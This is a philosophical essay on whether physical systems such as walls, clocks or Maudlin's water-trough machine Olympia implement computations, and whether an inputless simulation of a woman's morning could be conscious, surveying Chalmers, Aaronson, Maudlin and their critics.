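The philosopher Jack Copeland made this complaint about a similar claim by John Searle, who said that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar. As Scheutz explains in *Do Walls Compute After All?* (1998), Copeland constructs Searle's mapping by first recording the states of a real computer while it runs WordStar, then labelling states of the wall to match. The real computer does all the computing before the labels are assigned. Copeland therefore requires that nobody assigns the labels after the fact, and that the labelled system also satisfies the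 right counterfactuals.

Scheutz argues that a construction like Putnam's can meet both conditions. He also thinks that Copeland and Searle confuse whether an object could run a program with whether it is running that program now. He doesn't side with Searle, however, and concludes that we still lack an adequate account of implementation.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Scott Aaronson, 2011) gives a more exact version of the complaint. It considers a waterfall whose physics takes each initial state to a different final state. If we number some of the initial states, we can number the corresponding final states so that the waterfall appears to compute any rearrangement of the numbers, including one that encodes chess moves. But to play chess with the waterfall, we would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into an initial state and the final state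 back into a move. Aaronson expects that any such method would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory, in which case the waterfall would contribute nothing to the chess, regardless of who observes it.

Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, face a similar difficulty when they compare two problems by translating one into the other. If the translator is powerful enough to solve the first problem, it can ignore the second, and the translation shows nothing about how the two problems compare. Theorists therefore restrict the translator, for example by giving it very little memory. Aaronson thinks philosophers should restrict the translator too, and call a chess program equivalent to a waterfall only if a translator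 too weak to solve either problem can convert one into the other.

A similar restriction gives reasonable results for simple clocks. In the small machine with the dial at 1, the first reading means A, every even reading means B, and every later odd reading means C. The translator does almost no work, so it seems fair to say that a ticking clock implements a machine that mostly alternates between two states. The counting program is a less clear case. Reading *n* stands for the pair *n* and *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the translator can avoid the repeated additions, but it has to multiply. For Day, nobody knows how to find the reading that stands for the burn without simulating the woman's morning. On a computer running Day, though, the same short rule for reading the memory works at every step.

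David Manheim defends the argument from complexity in a 2024 forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. He argues that under Putnam's method even a list of whole numbers implements any program, because we can pair step *N* with the number *N*. The numbers don't compute anything, so he concludes that the computing happens when someone constructs the mapping. He adds that mapping arbitrary programs would require a solution to the halting problem. This last point doesn't apply to Putnam's theorem, which concerns automata with a finite number of states. An automaton with *n* states must repeat one of them within *n* steps, so we can always determine whether it halts.

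A commenter under the post objects that the mapping does nothing to move the popcorn, and that nobody has to write it down. A brain can be conscious before anyone has mapped its states onto a computation, so if computation is enough for consciousness, the popcorn shouldn't need a mapping either. Manheim answers that the question is where and when the computation occurred.

His answer resembles Yudkowsky's argument about the origins of the lookup table, and it has a similar weakness. If someone ran Day to label the clock's readings, a computationalist can say that the woman lived her day on that machine. But the pairing between readings and states exists mathematically even if nobody works it out, and Putnam's theorem requires only that it exists. Aaronson's version avoids this problem because it concerns how powerful a translator would have to be, even if nobody builds one. Another commenter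 grants that complexity rules out some interpretations, but points out that nobody has a complete method for interpreting computation objectively. Manheim concedes that "refuting" may be too strong a word.

Aaronson's conjecture is also harder to apply to Day than to chess, because Day has no input. A chess program has to deal with many positions, and complexity theory mostly measures how the work grows as the input gets larger. Aaronson acknowledges a related problem with perfect play on an ordinary chessboard, which might take about 10⁶⁰ steps but counts in the theory as a constant. He replies that constants are seldom large enough to make the theory irrelevant, but Day's entire running time is a constant. Taken literally, his test would disqualify the computer running Day as well as the clock, because any program that consults the computer could be replaced by an equally good one that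 prints "done" by itself.

We can avoid this result by treating Day as one of a family of simulations with different starting states. In an earlier discussion of what it means to know an answer, Aaronson similarly recommends considering infinite families of questions instead of single questions. But he admits that a question can belong to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard if we treat it as a question about large numbers in general, but easy if we treat it as one about numbers that end in 0. Day belongs to both a family of simulated days and the family of programs that print "done". If we choose the first family, we are asking what the computer would have done from other starting states, so the argument from complexity also depends on counterfactuals.

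## A simulated person with no contact with the outside

A clock with a dial can implement any finite-state automaton that has no input, and Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Day has no input either. If that rules out minds in Day, then nobody there burns her hand, even when a computer runs every step of her morning. But people can lose contact with the world around them, and few would say that they then no longer have minds.

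Chalmers considers people who are blind, deaf and completely paralysed. They seem to have minds without input or output, which would refute his claim that a mind must be able to function in more than one way. He answers that these people do implement an automaton with input. Because their sense organs have failed, they receive at best a single, constant "null" input. But if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex, the brain's state would change in interesting ways. We can therefore move the boundary of the system inward and count these stimulations as the inputs, instead of the light that reaches the eye. We can treat outputs in the same way.

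He takes a similar view of fate. Even if a person's life could follow only one path, that path would not describe her completely, because she would have acted differently if things around her had gone differently. This suggests that a person whose life is fixed can still have a mind, provided that the right facts hold about what she would have done in other circumstances.

### Dreams and noise

Standish (2018) argues in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that a dream is not an example of a mind without input, even though it can owe little to the sleeper's surroundings. A dreaming brain processes random data that it generates itself, such as noise at the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), which chaotic processes in the brain amplify. He therefore calls it "an unjustifiable assumption" to describe a dream as a program running without input.

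This is a reasonable point about brains, but it doesn't show that a simulated dreamer needs live noise. Engineers could record one night's synaptic noise and write it into the code, as they could with a day's camera feed, and the simulated brain would go through the same states as with live noise.

Standish suggests that computations without input can't be conscious, because a conscious computation must receive input from a physical environment that is not itself computational. He proposes this to answer the philosopher Tim Maudlin's argument against computationalism without assuming that many quantum worlds exist, and he doesn't base it on evidence about sleep. People who see another way to answer Maudlin don't need to accept it.

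The noise in Standish's example also comes from inside the head. It counts as input only if we draw the boundary around the network of nerve cells and leave the source of the noise outside. Like Chalmers, he finds an input by moving the boundary inward.

### Where the woman ends and the room begins

The same move works for Day. Let *w* be the state of the simulated woman, and let *r* be the state of the room and everything else in her world. At each step, the program computes a new state for each:

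*w*′ = *F*(*w*, *r*)

*r*′ = *G*(*w*, *r*)

Day has no input in the sense that each pair of *w* and *r* has exactly one successor, and nothing enters from outside. If we consider the woman alone, *r* is her input, and the same *w* can have different successors depending on *r*. For example, when she reaches for the pan, she gets burned only if it is hot. The machine and the program are the same in both descriptions, so whether something has an input depends on where we draw the boundary.

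The starting state of Day settled the pan's temperature, but the objection that the pan therefore could not have been cold may apply to ordinary pans too. If the physical universe is deterministic and nothing outside acts on it, the universe as a whole has no input, and each of us receives input only from other parts of it. We don't usually think we must settle whether physics is deterministic before we can say that anyone feels pain.

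The boundary argument only removes a reason for denying that the woman has a mind. It can't show that she has one, because almost any part of anything, including the pan, receives input from its surroundings. It also works only if different physical parts of the machine stand for the woman and the room, which is true of a computer running Day but not of a clock.

Embodied theories of consciousness would also put the boundary somewhere else, because they hold that experience may depend on the body, action and surroundings as well as the brain. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that an artificial system would then have to reproduce the whole arrangement of agent, body and world, which may be virtual. If the woman's experience belongs to that whole arrangement, the system that has the experience is the closed one, which has no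 input. A computationalist who accepts this needs an account of running a program that doesn't rely on input.

### Automata whose states have parts

Chalmers provides one with the combinatorial-state automaton, which he also offers as a second answer about the paralysed person. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ], rather than a single label, and each component has a finite number of possible values. Each component has its own rule, which determines its next value from the current values of all the components and any input. In practice, a rule often depends on only a few nearby components.

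*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) uses a Turing machine as an example. One component is the internal state of the head that reads the tape. Each square of the tape is another component, whose value consists of the symbol on the square and whether the head is there.

To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, with states that can be paired with that component's values. For every possible combination of values, even one that never occurs, being in the corresponding states must cause the regions to enter the states that the rules specify.

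A ring of three cells is enough to show what this adds. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its neighbours are the other two cells. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Suppose the ring starts at 100. The left cell's neighbours are both 0, so it becomes 0. The middle and right cells each have one neighbour at 1, so they become 1. The ring is now at 011. At the next step, the left cell's neighbours are both 1, so it stays at 0. The other two cells still have exactly one neighbour at 1, so they stay at 1, and the ring remains at 011.

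This program has no input, and a clock-driven display with three lamps can show the same sequence by showing 100 at the first tick and 011 at every tick after that. An observer who only watches can't tell the two devices apart. But suppose someone forces the program's middle cell, or the display's middle lamp, to 1 at the start and then lets go.

| Device | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
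| Ring, left alone | 100 | 011 | 011 |
| Display, left alone | 100 | 011 | 011 |
| Ring, middle cell forced to 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Display, middle lamp forced to 1 | 110 | 011 | 011 |

In the altered ring, the left and middle cells each have one neighbour at 1, while the right cell has two, so the ring stays at 110. The clock still switches the display to 011, because the lamps have no effect on one another.

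Most of this structure disappears if we ignore the cells and give each of the eight patterns a single label. The patterns form four pairs, in which 100 leads to 011, 010 to 101, 001 to 110, and 111 to 000. The second pattern in each pair leads to itself. A clock with four dial settings can match these four identical chains, though it has no middle cell that we could force to a particular value.

### Testing whether a program without input is running

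The ring shows how "it is running" can be a testable physical claim about a program that accepts no input. A tester can set the cells to each of the eight patterns in turn and check which pattern comes next. A device that went from each pattern to one of the eight at random would pass all eight tests about once in 17 million attempts (8⁸).

Watching a single run is a much weaker test. Standish describes two programs that are identical except that one instruction combines two true-or-false values with "or" in the first program and with "and" in the second. When the two values are the same, both instructions give the same result, so the programs pass through the same states. We would have to change one of the values to see the difference.

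To test Day, engineers could stop the computer at breakfast, change the pan's temperature in memory from hot to cold, and start the computer again. If the computer is running the simulation, the woman's hand no longer burns, and her morning goes differently. If the computer is replaying a record, it still goes through the recorded states of pain. It prints "done" at the end in both cases, so the test doesn't rely on the output. The engineers could test a copy of the machine and leave the original run alone. Some philosophers doubt that possibilities nobody tests could make any difference to what she feels.

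A device can also pass this kind of test and still differ from the ring. Kanai and Ma compare a system whose two variables repeatedly update each other to an "unfolded" circuit, which has new components for every step. An unfolded ring would have a row of three cells for each step, and each row would compute its values from the row before. If we force the middle cell of the first row to 1, the later rows correctly show 110. But to hold the middle cell at 1 throughout, we would have to hold one cell in the ring and a different cell in every row of the circuit. Kanai and Ma count these as different mechanisms because no single part of the circuit serves as the middle cell over time. They leave open whether this difference matters for consciousness.

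### Can automata with parts be matched trivially too?

Chalmers calculates how unlikely an arbitrary object is to meet his conditions by chance. An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states. Each state must lead to the right successor out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so an arbitrary set of physical states has less than one chance in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) of satisfying all the rules.

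This number of rules does not by itself rule out a trivial implementation. A finite-state automaton with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ unstructured states has just as many rules, and a clock and dial satisfy them all because we choose how to pair their states with the automaton's. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) points out that Chalmers at first thought requiring reliable transitions was enough to block such arguments, but later showed that it isn't. Blocking them also depends on requiring the system to have separate parts.

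Chalmers explains why the parts must be in different places. If any grouping of physical states could count as the value of a component, we could take the clock and dial that match the ring's eight patterns and say that the "middle cell" is 1 whenever the reading stands for 010, 011, 110 or 111. If we defined the other two cells in the same way, the clock and dial would implement the ring.

But requiring a fixed region for each component may exclude real computers, because virtual memory doesn't keep a value in one place. Chalmers suggests that we could find a looser condition that still keeps the components independent. He also suggests that we could say the computer implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers that record where each value is, and then relate this automaton mathematically to the simpler one.

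He finds that his definition admits a false implementation even with separate regions. To build one for the ring, we write 1, 0 and 0 in three regions. At each step, every region receives a copy of what all three contained, in order, so after one step each region contains 100. We read this as 0 in the left region and as 1 in the other two, which gives 011. If we force the middle region to 1 at the start, each region will contain 110 after one step. We read this as 1 in the left and middle regions and as 0 in the right, which gives 110. The device passes the test that the display failed, but it only copies symbols, and the ring's rule enters only through how we choose to read them.

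Chalmers replies that no physical system could do this for long. The contents of each region triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. With *n* components, they grow by a factor of *n* at each step. A device that imitated a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity. He argues that any similar trick must produce the same kind of growth, because each region must depend on everything that all the regions previously contained.

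This is a good reply for Day, which has many components and runs for many steps, but it is weaker for small programs. After ten steps of the ring, each region would contain 59,049 symbols, which would easily fit on a memory chip. Chalmers agrees that such systems shouldn't count, whatever their size. He suggests requiring that each transition have a uniform mechanism behind it or that the states be causally relevant, but he doesn't work out either condition.

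Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without input have trivial implementations very similar to the ones they were meant to exclude. Day is finite and has no input, so this objection applies to it directly. The objection also contradicts Chalmers's claim that combinatorial structure protects even automata without input from trivial implementation. Sprevak also concludes that Chalmers's account fails to block the triviality arguments.

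Both critics also doubt that the new automata describe how a program works. Brown points out that they can perform any computation in a single step, since a component's rule may depend in any way on the whole previous state. One such automaton could go from Day's starting state to "done" in one step. Sprevak objects that a Turing machine separates the symbols it works on from the head that controls the work, and that translating it into a list of components loses this distinction. A computationalist therefore has to specify which combinatorial-state automaton Day is, and can't settle this from Day's starting state and output.

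These objections count against Chalmers's definition as a complete account of implementation. They don't affect the comparison between the ring and the display, because the two respond differently when someone forces a cell, whichever definition we adopt.

### Who chooses the parts?

A remaining objection is that somebody chose to describe the ring as three cells. If the observer chooses how to divide it into parts, then the observer apparently also chooses which program it runs, and the woman's pain would depend on how someone describes the computer.

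Chalmers accepts that one object implements many automata. His own desktop computer was running a text editor and a clock program at the same time, and he sees no reason to call either *the* computation it performed. He says implementation is relative to our interests to this "very limited extent", but once we have specified an automaton, whether the object implements it is an objective question.

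The ring illustrates both points. Suppose we record only how many cells are on. If none are on, none will be on at the next step. One cell on leads to two, two stays at two, and three leads to none. The ring therefore implements a machine with four states as well as one with three cells, and both descriptions pass every test. Now suppose we describe the whole ring by its left cell alone. From 100 the left cell goes to 0, but from 110 it stays at 1. No rule based on the left cell alone fits both cases, so this description is false, even if somebody finds it useful. It becomes correct if we count the other two cells as input, which is the boundary argument on a smaller scale.

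Kanai and Ma require this kind of closure for a division into states to belong to the system itself. Physical processes within the system must also support the transitions, and interventions must change them systematically. They think a clever coding of a system's states could satisfy ordinary definitions of implementation and still fail these conditions, because the observer's code would determine the groupings. They also allow that a system might be conscious at more than one level of description at once.

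Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about minds. If one computer ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. He therefore suggests attributing a mind to a system together with an automaton it implements, instead of to the system alone. A computer running Day also implements a simple automaton that waits a long time and then prints "done". On his view, that description is correct, but it doesn't rule out the description that includes the woman and the pan. A timer that prints "done" after the same delay fits only the simple description.

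## Maudlin's Olympia: a machine whose spare parts never move

When the engineers change the pan's temperature in Day's memory, they learn what the computer would have done on a different morning, none of which it did on the morning when the pan was hot. If this test distinguishes a real run from a replay, the difference depends at least partly on events that never happened. A computationalist then has to explain how those events could affect what the woman felt.

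Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, uses this difficulty to argue that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. He describes a machine called Olympia that meets every condition on what it would have done in other circumstances, but on one particular run does no more than a replay would. None of the machinery that lets it meet those conditions moves during that run. Colin Klein, in *Computation, Consciousness, and "Computation and Consciousness"*, points out that the argument doesn't need Putnam's claim that ordinary objects implement every automaton. Maudlin assumes that the right counterfactual conditions rule out rocks as implementations, and his target is a computationalist who relies on those conditions.

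### Three premises

The first premise, the sufficiency condition, is that running the right program is enough for any kind of experience. For a toothache, for example, there would be some program *π*, some tape contents *τ* and some sequence of machine states such that any machine has a toothache while it runs *π* on *τ* and goes through that sequence. Because *τ* is fixed in advance, *π* running on *τ* amounts to an inputless program. For Day, *π* would be the code and *τ* the contents of memory at the start.

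Under the necessity condition, a system can have the toothache only if we can describe it as a Turing machine performing some nontrivial computation. Without this condition, a system with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, and computation would not be essential to consciousness.

Maudlin's third premise, which he calls the supervenience thesis, is that what is experienced during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period. Two systems engaged in exactly the same activity therefore have the same experiences, if they have any. He supports this by noting that experiences happen at particular times, such as Sam's toothache at 12:05, and that stimulating parts of the brain at a given moment can cause pains and visual experiences at that moment. His argument relies only on a modest consequence of the thesis. Bringing an object into the room or taking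 it away can't start or end an experience in a system if the object doesn't physically interact with that system.

Maudlin also gives no weight to the intuition that a computer made of odd materials couldn't feel pain. Opponents of computationalism often appeal to it by imagining computers built from windmills and old beer cans. He admits that he can't see how pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but he can't see how impulses in nerve cells do it either. He asks instead how little a machine could do and still count as running *π* on *τ*, or in his words, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?"

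Maudlin limits how little a machine can do and still count as running a program. A rock on a table does not go from one state to another just because we call its first minute there one state and its second minute another. The states must be physically meaningful, a change of state must be a physical activity, and we must be able to say what state the machine is in without mentioning the tape.

### Building the machine

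Maudlin begins with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs *π*. He imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, though any material would do. Its tape is a long row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes to it by filling it or opening its drain.

We can alter the troughs in two ways without changing the computation. We can reorder them if we give Klara a map of the new arrangement. We can also connect two troughs with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level and count as one address that Klara can reach from two places. We can therefore lay out the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them when it runs *π* on *τ*. If Klara returns to a trough, we put a second trough at the later position and connect it to the first. Klara still reads, calculates and consults its map, but its head now moves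 one trough to the right at each step.

A much simpler device could do the same things to the water. Maudlin replaces Klara with an armature, a mechanical arm that carries a running hose from left to right. Where Klara would have emptied a trough, the arm strikes a rod that opens the drain. Where Klara would have filled one, the hose fills it, and where Klara would have left it alone, a barrier keeps the water out. Four steps might go like this:

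| Step | Trough | Water when the arm arrives | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | Full | Empties it |
| 1 | Second | Full | Leaves it alone |
| 2 | Third | Empty | Fills it |
| 3 | First again, through a pipe | Empty | Fills it |

The arm makes all the right changes in the right order, and we could call each of its positions a state. But its motion doesn't depend on the water. If the second trough had been empty, *π* might have required Klara to do something different, while the arm would have carried on as before. Maudlin concludes that if the arm computes anything, it computes only a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. In a footnote he adds that this isn't quite true of the arm as described, because a trough that it leaves alone keeps whatever water it had. To make the result constant, we would have to give each of those troughs a rod or remove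 its barrier, depending on whether it should end up empty or full.

The arm therefore resembles the program that only prints 5050. Both produce a result that somebody built into them, though the arm also goes through the intermediate changes. A computationalist can't accept that what the arm does is enough for a toothache, because the necessity condition requires a nontrivial computation.

So far the computationalist has no reason to worry, because the arm isn't running *π*. To add what it lacks, Maudlin puts a float in every trough and latches it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it reaches the trough, before it changes the water level. In the example, the floats for steps 0 and 1 are up and those for steps 2 and 3 are down. The float for step 3 shows why the latches are needed. Its trough is full when the run begins, because a pipe connects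 it to the first trough, and only the latch holds the float down until the arm has emptied both.

Next he makes many copies of Klara and jams the gears of each with a block of wood. One copy stands at each trough, stopped in the state Klara would be in at that step, and a chain connects its block to the float. If the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, that copy of Klara starts up, and another chain stops the arm. One further copy takes over if the arm reaches the end of its row. He calls the whole assembly Olympia.

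Suppose someone drains the second trough before the start. The arm empties the first trough as usual, then reaches the second and releases the latch. The float drops, and the second copy of Klara starts in the right state at an empty trough and does whatever *π* requires. Whatever the tape contains, a copy of Klara takes over at the first trough where the arm would have gone wrong. Maudlin defines Olympia as being in a given state of *π* if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough where the state belongs. Under this definition, Olympia goes through the right states for every possible tape, and Maudlin holds that being programmed with *π* is nothing more than having these dispositions.

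### How the premises collide

If Olympia runs on *τ* itself, every trough contains what it should when the arm arrives, so no float moves and no chain tightens. All the copies of Klara stay frozen, and their gears may not even be touching. Since Olympia is running *π* on *τ*, the sufficiency condition implies that there is a toothache.

If we remove the copies of Klara and run the arm again, exactly the same activity takes place, so by the supervenience thesis there must again be a toothache. But without the copies, nothing performs a nontrivial computation, so by the necessity condition there is no toothache. These conclusions contradict each other, so the three premises can't all be true.

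Maudlin thinks that a computationalist can hardly give up sufficiency, and that giving up necessity would "tear the guts out" of the theory. The remaining option is to give up the supervenience thesis. A computationalist might keep the thesis by claiming that the copies of Klara change the machine's activity, since they change what would have happened if the tape had been different. Maudlin answers with an example from Kevin Kelly. In a deterministic pinball machine, a ball released from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. If we remove a few pins that the ball never comes near, it still takes that path, and a physicist would explain each bounce just as before. Yet the counterfactuals have changed, because a ball pushed harder might have hit one of the missing pins.

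Counterfactuals thus depend on the whole machine, including any parts that stay inactive during the process that takes place. If every difference in counterfactuals counted as a difference in activity, the supervenience thesis would be too easy to satisfy. Maudlin says that even a believer in immaterial souls could then accept it, by calling every change in the soul a change in physical activity.

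Maudlin also gives two smaller changes, since removing a solar system of clockwork might still seem bound to disturb something. In the first, we hang a thin piece of metal between the stationary gears of each copy of Klara, without touching them. The copies would now jam if a chain ever released them, and Olympia no longer runs *π*. In the second, the chains slowly rust. Olympia has a toothache on every run until the chains are so weak that they would snap if pulled, and from then on it has none, though nothing happens inside the machine at that moment.

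### Does experience depend only on what happens?

A computationalist can also reject the supervenience thesis and say that experience depends on the whole physical state of a system, idle parts included. Maudlin asks what this would mean for neuroscience. Suppose future researchers can record the activity of every nerve cell in a brain, and two recordings of the same person match exactly. They would naturally conclude that the person had the same experience twice. But after the first recording, someone may have cut a nerve connection that played no part in the activity recorded either time. This computationalist would then have to wonder whether the person was conscious the second time.

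This example proves less than it seems to. Maudlin himself says that presumably infinitely many programs would make a system capable of consciousness, and a brain with one connection fewer may well run another of them. A computationalist can therefore say that a single cut makes no difference. The computationalist has more trouble if we cut every connection the brain didn't use during the period. What remains would go through the same activity but could do little else, and the computationalist has to say that the experience changed or stopped at some stage.

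*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious digital machines, describes the general problem that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. It cites Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by interfering with mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. Nobody expects to anaesthetise a patient by disabling nerve cells that would have stayed silent anyway. The point is persuasive, but a drug that reaches the whole brain affects active and silent cells alike, so it doesn't test the two separately.

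The same survey illustrates the problem with a circuit that gives 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit computes "and", and if 5 volts stands for 0, it computes "or". This illustrates the point about counterfactuals poorly, because the two readings differ only in their labels, and the circuit would respond to every input in the same way on both. Olympia is a much better example, because putting metal in its gears changes how the machine would respond to other inputs without changing the labels.

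Not everyone shares the intuition behind the supervenience thesis. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal power that a system's parts have over one another, and counts even inactive parts. The survey also notes that a zero can carry information, as when an artificial neuron doesn't fire. But the next layer of the network uses that zero to calculate its own values, whereas no part of Olympia receives any input from the frozen gears of the Klaras while the arm is moving.

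The survey places the objection among those that would defeat computational functionalism without ruling out conscious computers. Maudlin interprets his argument the same way. He allows that a brain made of silicon, or even of water pipes, may be conscious, provided that its parts act on one another as the parts of a brain do. He rejects only the further step of replacing these interactions with a merely informational link. For example, an intact chain lying slack carries information about the tape to the blocked Klara, because it would have moved if the tape had been different, whereas a rusted chain lying equally slack carries none.

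He also thinks computationalists need the intuition themselves. They often ask us to imagine replacing somebody's nerve cells with silicon chips, one by one, and to agree that the person's mind would survive. The example persuades us because the pattern of activity stays the same. If an untouched piece of metal in a stationary gearbox can end a toothache, we can hardly be confident that the mind would survive replacing nerve cells with chips.

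### A single calculation and the whole program

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, argues that the three premises are compatible and that Maudlin has confused an algorithm with the particular calculations it performs. Her example is a machine that multiplies whole numbers, represented by water levels in tanks. If one of the two numbers always happens to be zero, the answer is always zero, so the machine only ever drains tanks, and an observer might think it computed a constant function. To count as running a multiplication program, it also needs machinery for multiplying 3 by 4, and this machinery never moves. We could repeat the argument about Olympia for this machine, but nobody would conclude that a computational account of multiplication is impossible.

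In her view, each act of multiplying depends only on the machine's activity at the time, but running the multiplication program also involves calculations the machine could have performed. Likewise, a particular experience depends on what is happening now, while being a conscious system also requires that other inputs could produce other experiences.

The comparison with multiplication leaves out the supervenience thesis, which is the premise that produces the contradiction. Nobody believes that whether a machine is running a multiplication program depends only on what it does during one calculation, so idle machinery can matter there without contradiction. Maudlin applies the thesis to toothaches because a toothache happens at a particular time. He agrees that it is more plausible that intelligence or understanding depends on dispositions, but he doubts that this saves a computational account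 of them. Olympia would then solve a problem intelligently with the metal out of the way and stupidly with the metal in place, even though its movements would be the same.

Hardcastle accepts that the arm alone has the experience, "just because it gives the appropriate output for the input it receives", but in her terms it isn't a conscious system. She compares it to leaves in her garden that the wind briefly blows into a copy of her brain state on waking. She thinks the leaves would have the experience for that moment, although they are not conscious.

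Hardcastle's reply avoids the contradiction by giving up the necessity condition. On her view, the arm has the toothache even though it performs no nontrivial computation. Applied to Day, the reply may imply more than she wanted. Day and Word both receive no input and give the same output. If having an experience just is giving the appropriate output for an input, then Word contains the woman's experience of her burnt hand. Hardcastle also speaks of nerve cells firing in the correct order. Taking that as her condition would exclude Word, but a replay of Day's states would still meet it.

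### Counting the idle parts

A bolder reply is that the frozen Klaras are part of the machine and that it is fine for them to make a difference. Maloney (1999), in *Re: Implementation*, a post to an internet discussion list, credits this view to Jacques Mallah. To identify the computation a system performs, one has to consider the whole system, including parts that don't interact with the others on a given run. The second set of blocks changes what Olympia would do, so it changes the program. Since consciousness depends on the program, the supervenience thesis is false for machines like Olympia, even if it holds for brains.

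Maloney also complains that the construction uses a kind of trick that Maudlin had forbidden. The builder has to know what Klara does on *τ* to put the troughs in order and set the rods and barriers, so Olympia has a record of one particular run built into it. Olympia would then be a short step from a rock whose states we define to match the same run, with a complete computer standing by in case the input is different.

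The record does exist, and a computationalist might naturally look there for the toothache, since somebody may have run Klara to obtain it. But the record doesn't make the construction illegitimate. Maudlin's rule against the rock requires states to be physical states and changes to be physical activities, and Olympia's arm physically moves and fills troughs. Chalmers's conditions for implementation also don't depend on how a machine's builder knew where to put the parts.

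In the same discussion, Bruno Marchal asked how an inactive block could be necessary for an experience during a single run. Maloney again answered that inactive parts change the counterfactuals and therefore the program. This answer is consistent, but it repeats the claim Marchal found mysterious.

Someone who holds this view can make a stronger case from what Olympia does at each trough. The arm releases a latch, which frees the float to move. If the trough is full, the water holds the float up; without the water, the float would fall. So Olympia checks at every step whether the run has left its expected course, which the arm alone doesn't do. Even when it finds no deviation, Olympia is doing something that a simple replay doesn't, so the activity in the two cases is not quite the same.

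That difference is real, so we shouldn't compare Olympia with the bare arm. But Maudlin's smaller changes don't rely on that comparison. If only the chains rust and the floats stay in place, Olympia still makes every check. The latches open and the water holds up the floats as before, but a failed check would no longer lead to anything. With its floats disconnected, the arm does the same thing to every tape, just as the bare arm does. So the checking can't make the difference between running *π* and not running it, unless the parts that would act on a failed check count too.

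Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, defends the requirement that a system make the right transitions even from states that never occur. As part of this defence, he uses a "partial-brain" argument against arguments from the gradual replacement of nerve cells. Suppose that surgeons remove a piece of a brain and send the rest the same signals that the missing piece would have sent. The remaining cells then behave as they would have done anyway. If the surgeons continue until no cells are left, the experience must have faded or stopped at some point, even though the behaviour of the remaining cells never changed.

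This is a good answer to one of Maudlin's rhetorical questions. He asks how the rest of Olympia could "know" that the chains had become too weak, and the partial brain suggests that an experience can change even though the remaining parts behave exactly as before. But the partial brain doesn't refute the supervenience thesis, because the surgeons changed the brain's total activity by removing active cells, whereas no activity is lost when a slack chain rusts.

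If idle parts count, experience also depends on very remote facts. Suppose we alter one of the blocked Klaras so that, if a chain ever released it, it would first run a long, unrelated calculation and return to *π* only when the calculation ended. On *τ*, no chain ever releases it. The delay alone wouldn't matter, since a computer can run as slowly as we like without changing its program. Whether Olympia runs *π*, and so whether there is a toothache, would therefore depend on whether a calculation that never begins would ever end if it were started. No general method can decide this for every calculation. A determined computationalist can accept this dependence, because the calculation either would end or would not, but it is hard to see why that should affect whether there is a toothache.

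### Counting only the parts that act

The opposite strategy is to keep the supervenience thesis and deny that Olympia runs *π* on *τ* in the way that consciousness requires. Eric Barnes (1991) does this in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, arguing that what matters is how a system's activity came about. The water that Klara found earlier is among the causes of its filling a trough, whereas the arm fills a trough because somebody left out a barrier there, and the water plays no part. Olympia and Klara may therefore have all the same dispositions without performing the same computation on *τ*. On this view, the toothache occurs in Klara but in neither version of Olympia, so adding or removing the metal doesn't affect whether it occurs.

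This seems the most natural reply, and it matches the causal sense of "run", in which earlier states must bring about later ones by the program's rules. But it requires rejecting the definition on which Maudlin based the argument, that having the program is nothing more than having the right dispositions. It also needs an account of what it is for one state to bring about the next *by a rule*, since a rule also covers cases that don't arise. If we look only at the causes at work in one run, we find that a full trough led to an empty one, which is consistent with many different rules.

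Gary Bartlett (2012) describes the resulting dilemma in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*. A computing system must be sensitive to its input, since otherwise rocks and pails of water compute and may have minds. But sensitivity depends on what the system would do given other inputs, so requiring it for experience conflicts with the thesis that experience depends on activity. A computationalist who keeps the requirement has to accept that a piece of metal in a stationary gearbox can stop a toothache.

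Klein had tried to find a position between the two in *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (2008). He proposes that implementing a program depends on the dispositions of the material that is active during the run. For example, a cell in the ring of three cells is disposed to follow its rule because of how it is made, and it has that disposition on every run, whatever its neighbours are. The system needs no additional idle structure, and it can implement a program for some inputs without being able to handle them all. On this view, the spare Klaras add nothing to the computation that the arm performs on *τ*, and the conflict with the supervenience thesis disappears. Bartlett argues that this attempt to rescue computational theories of experience fails.

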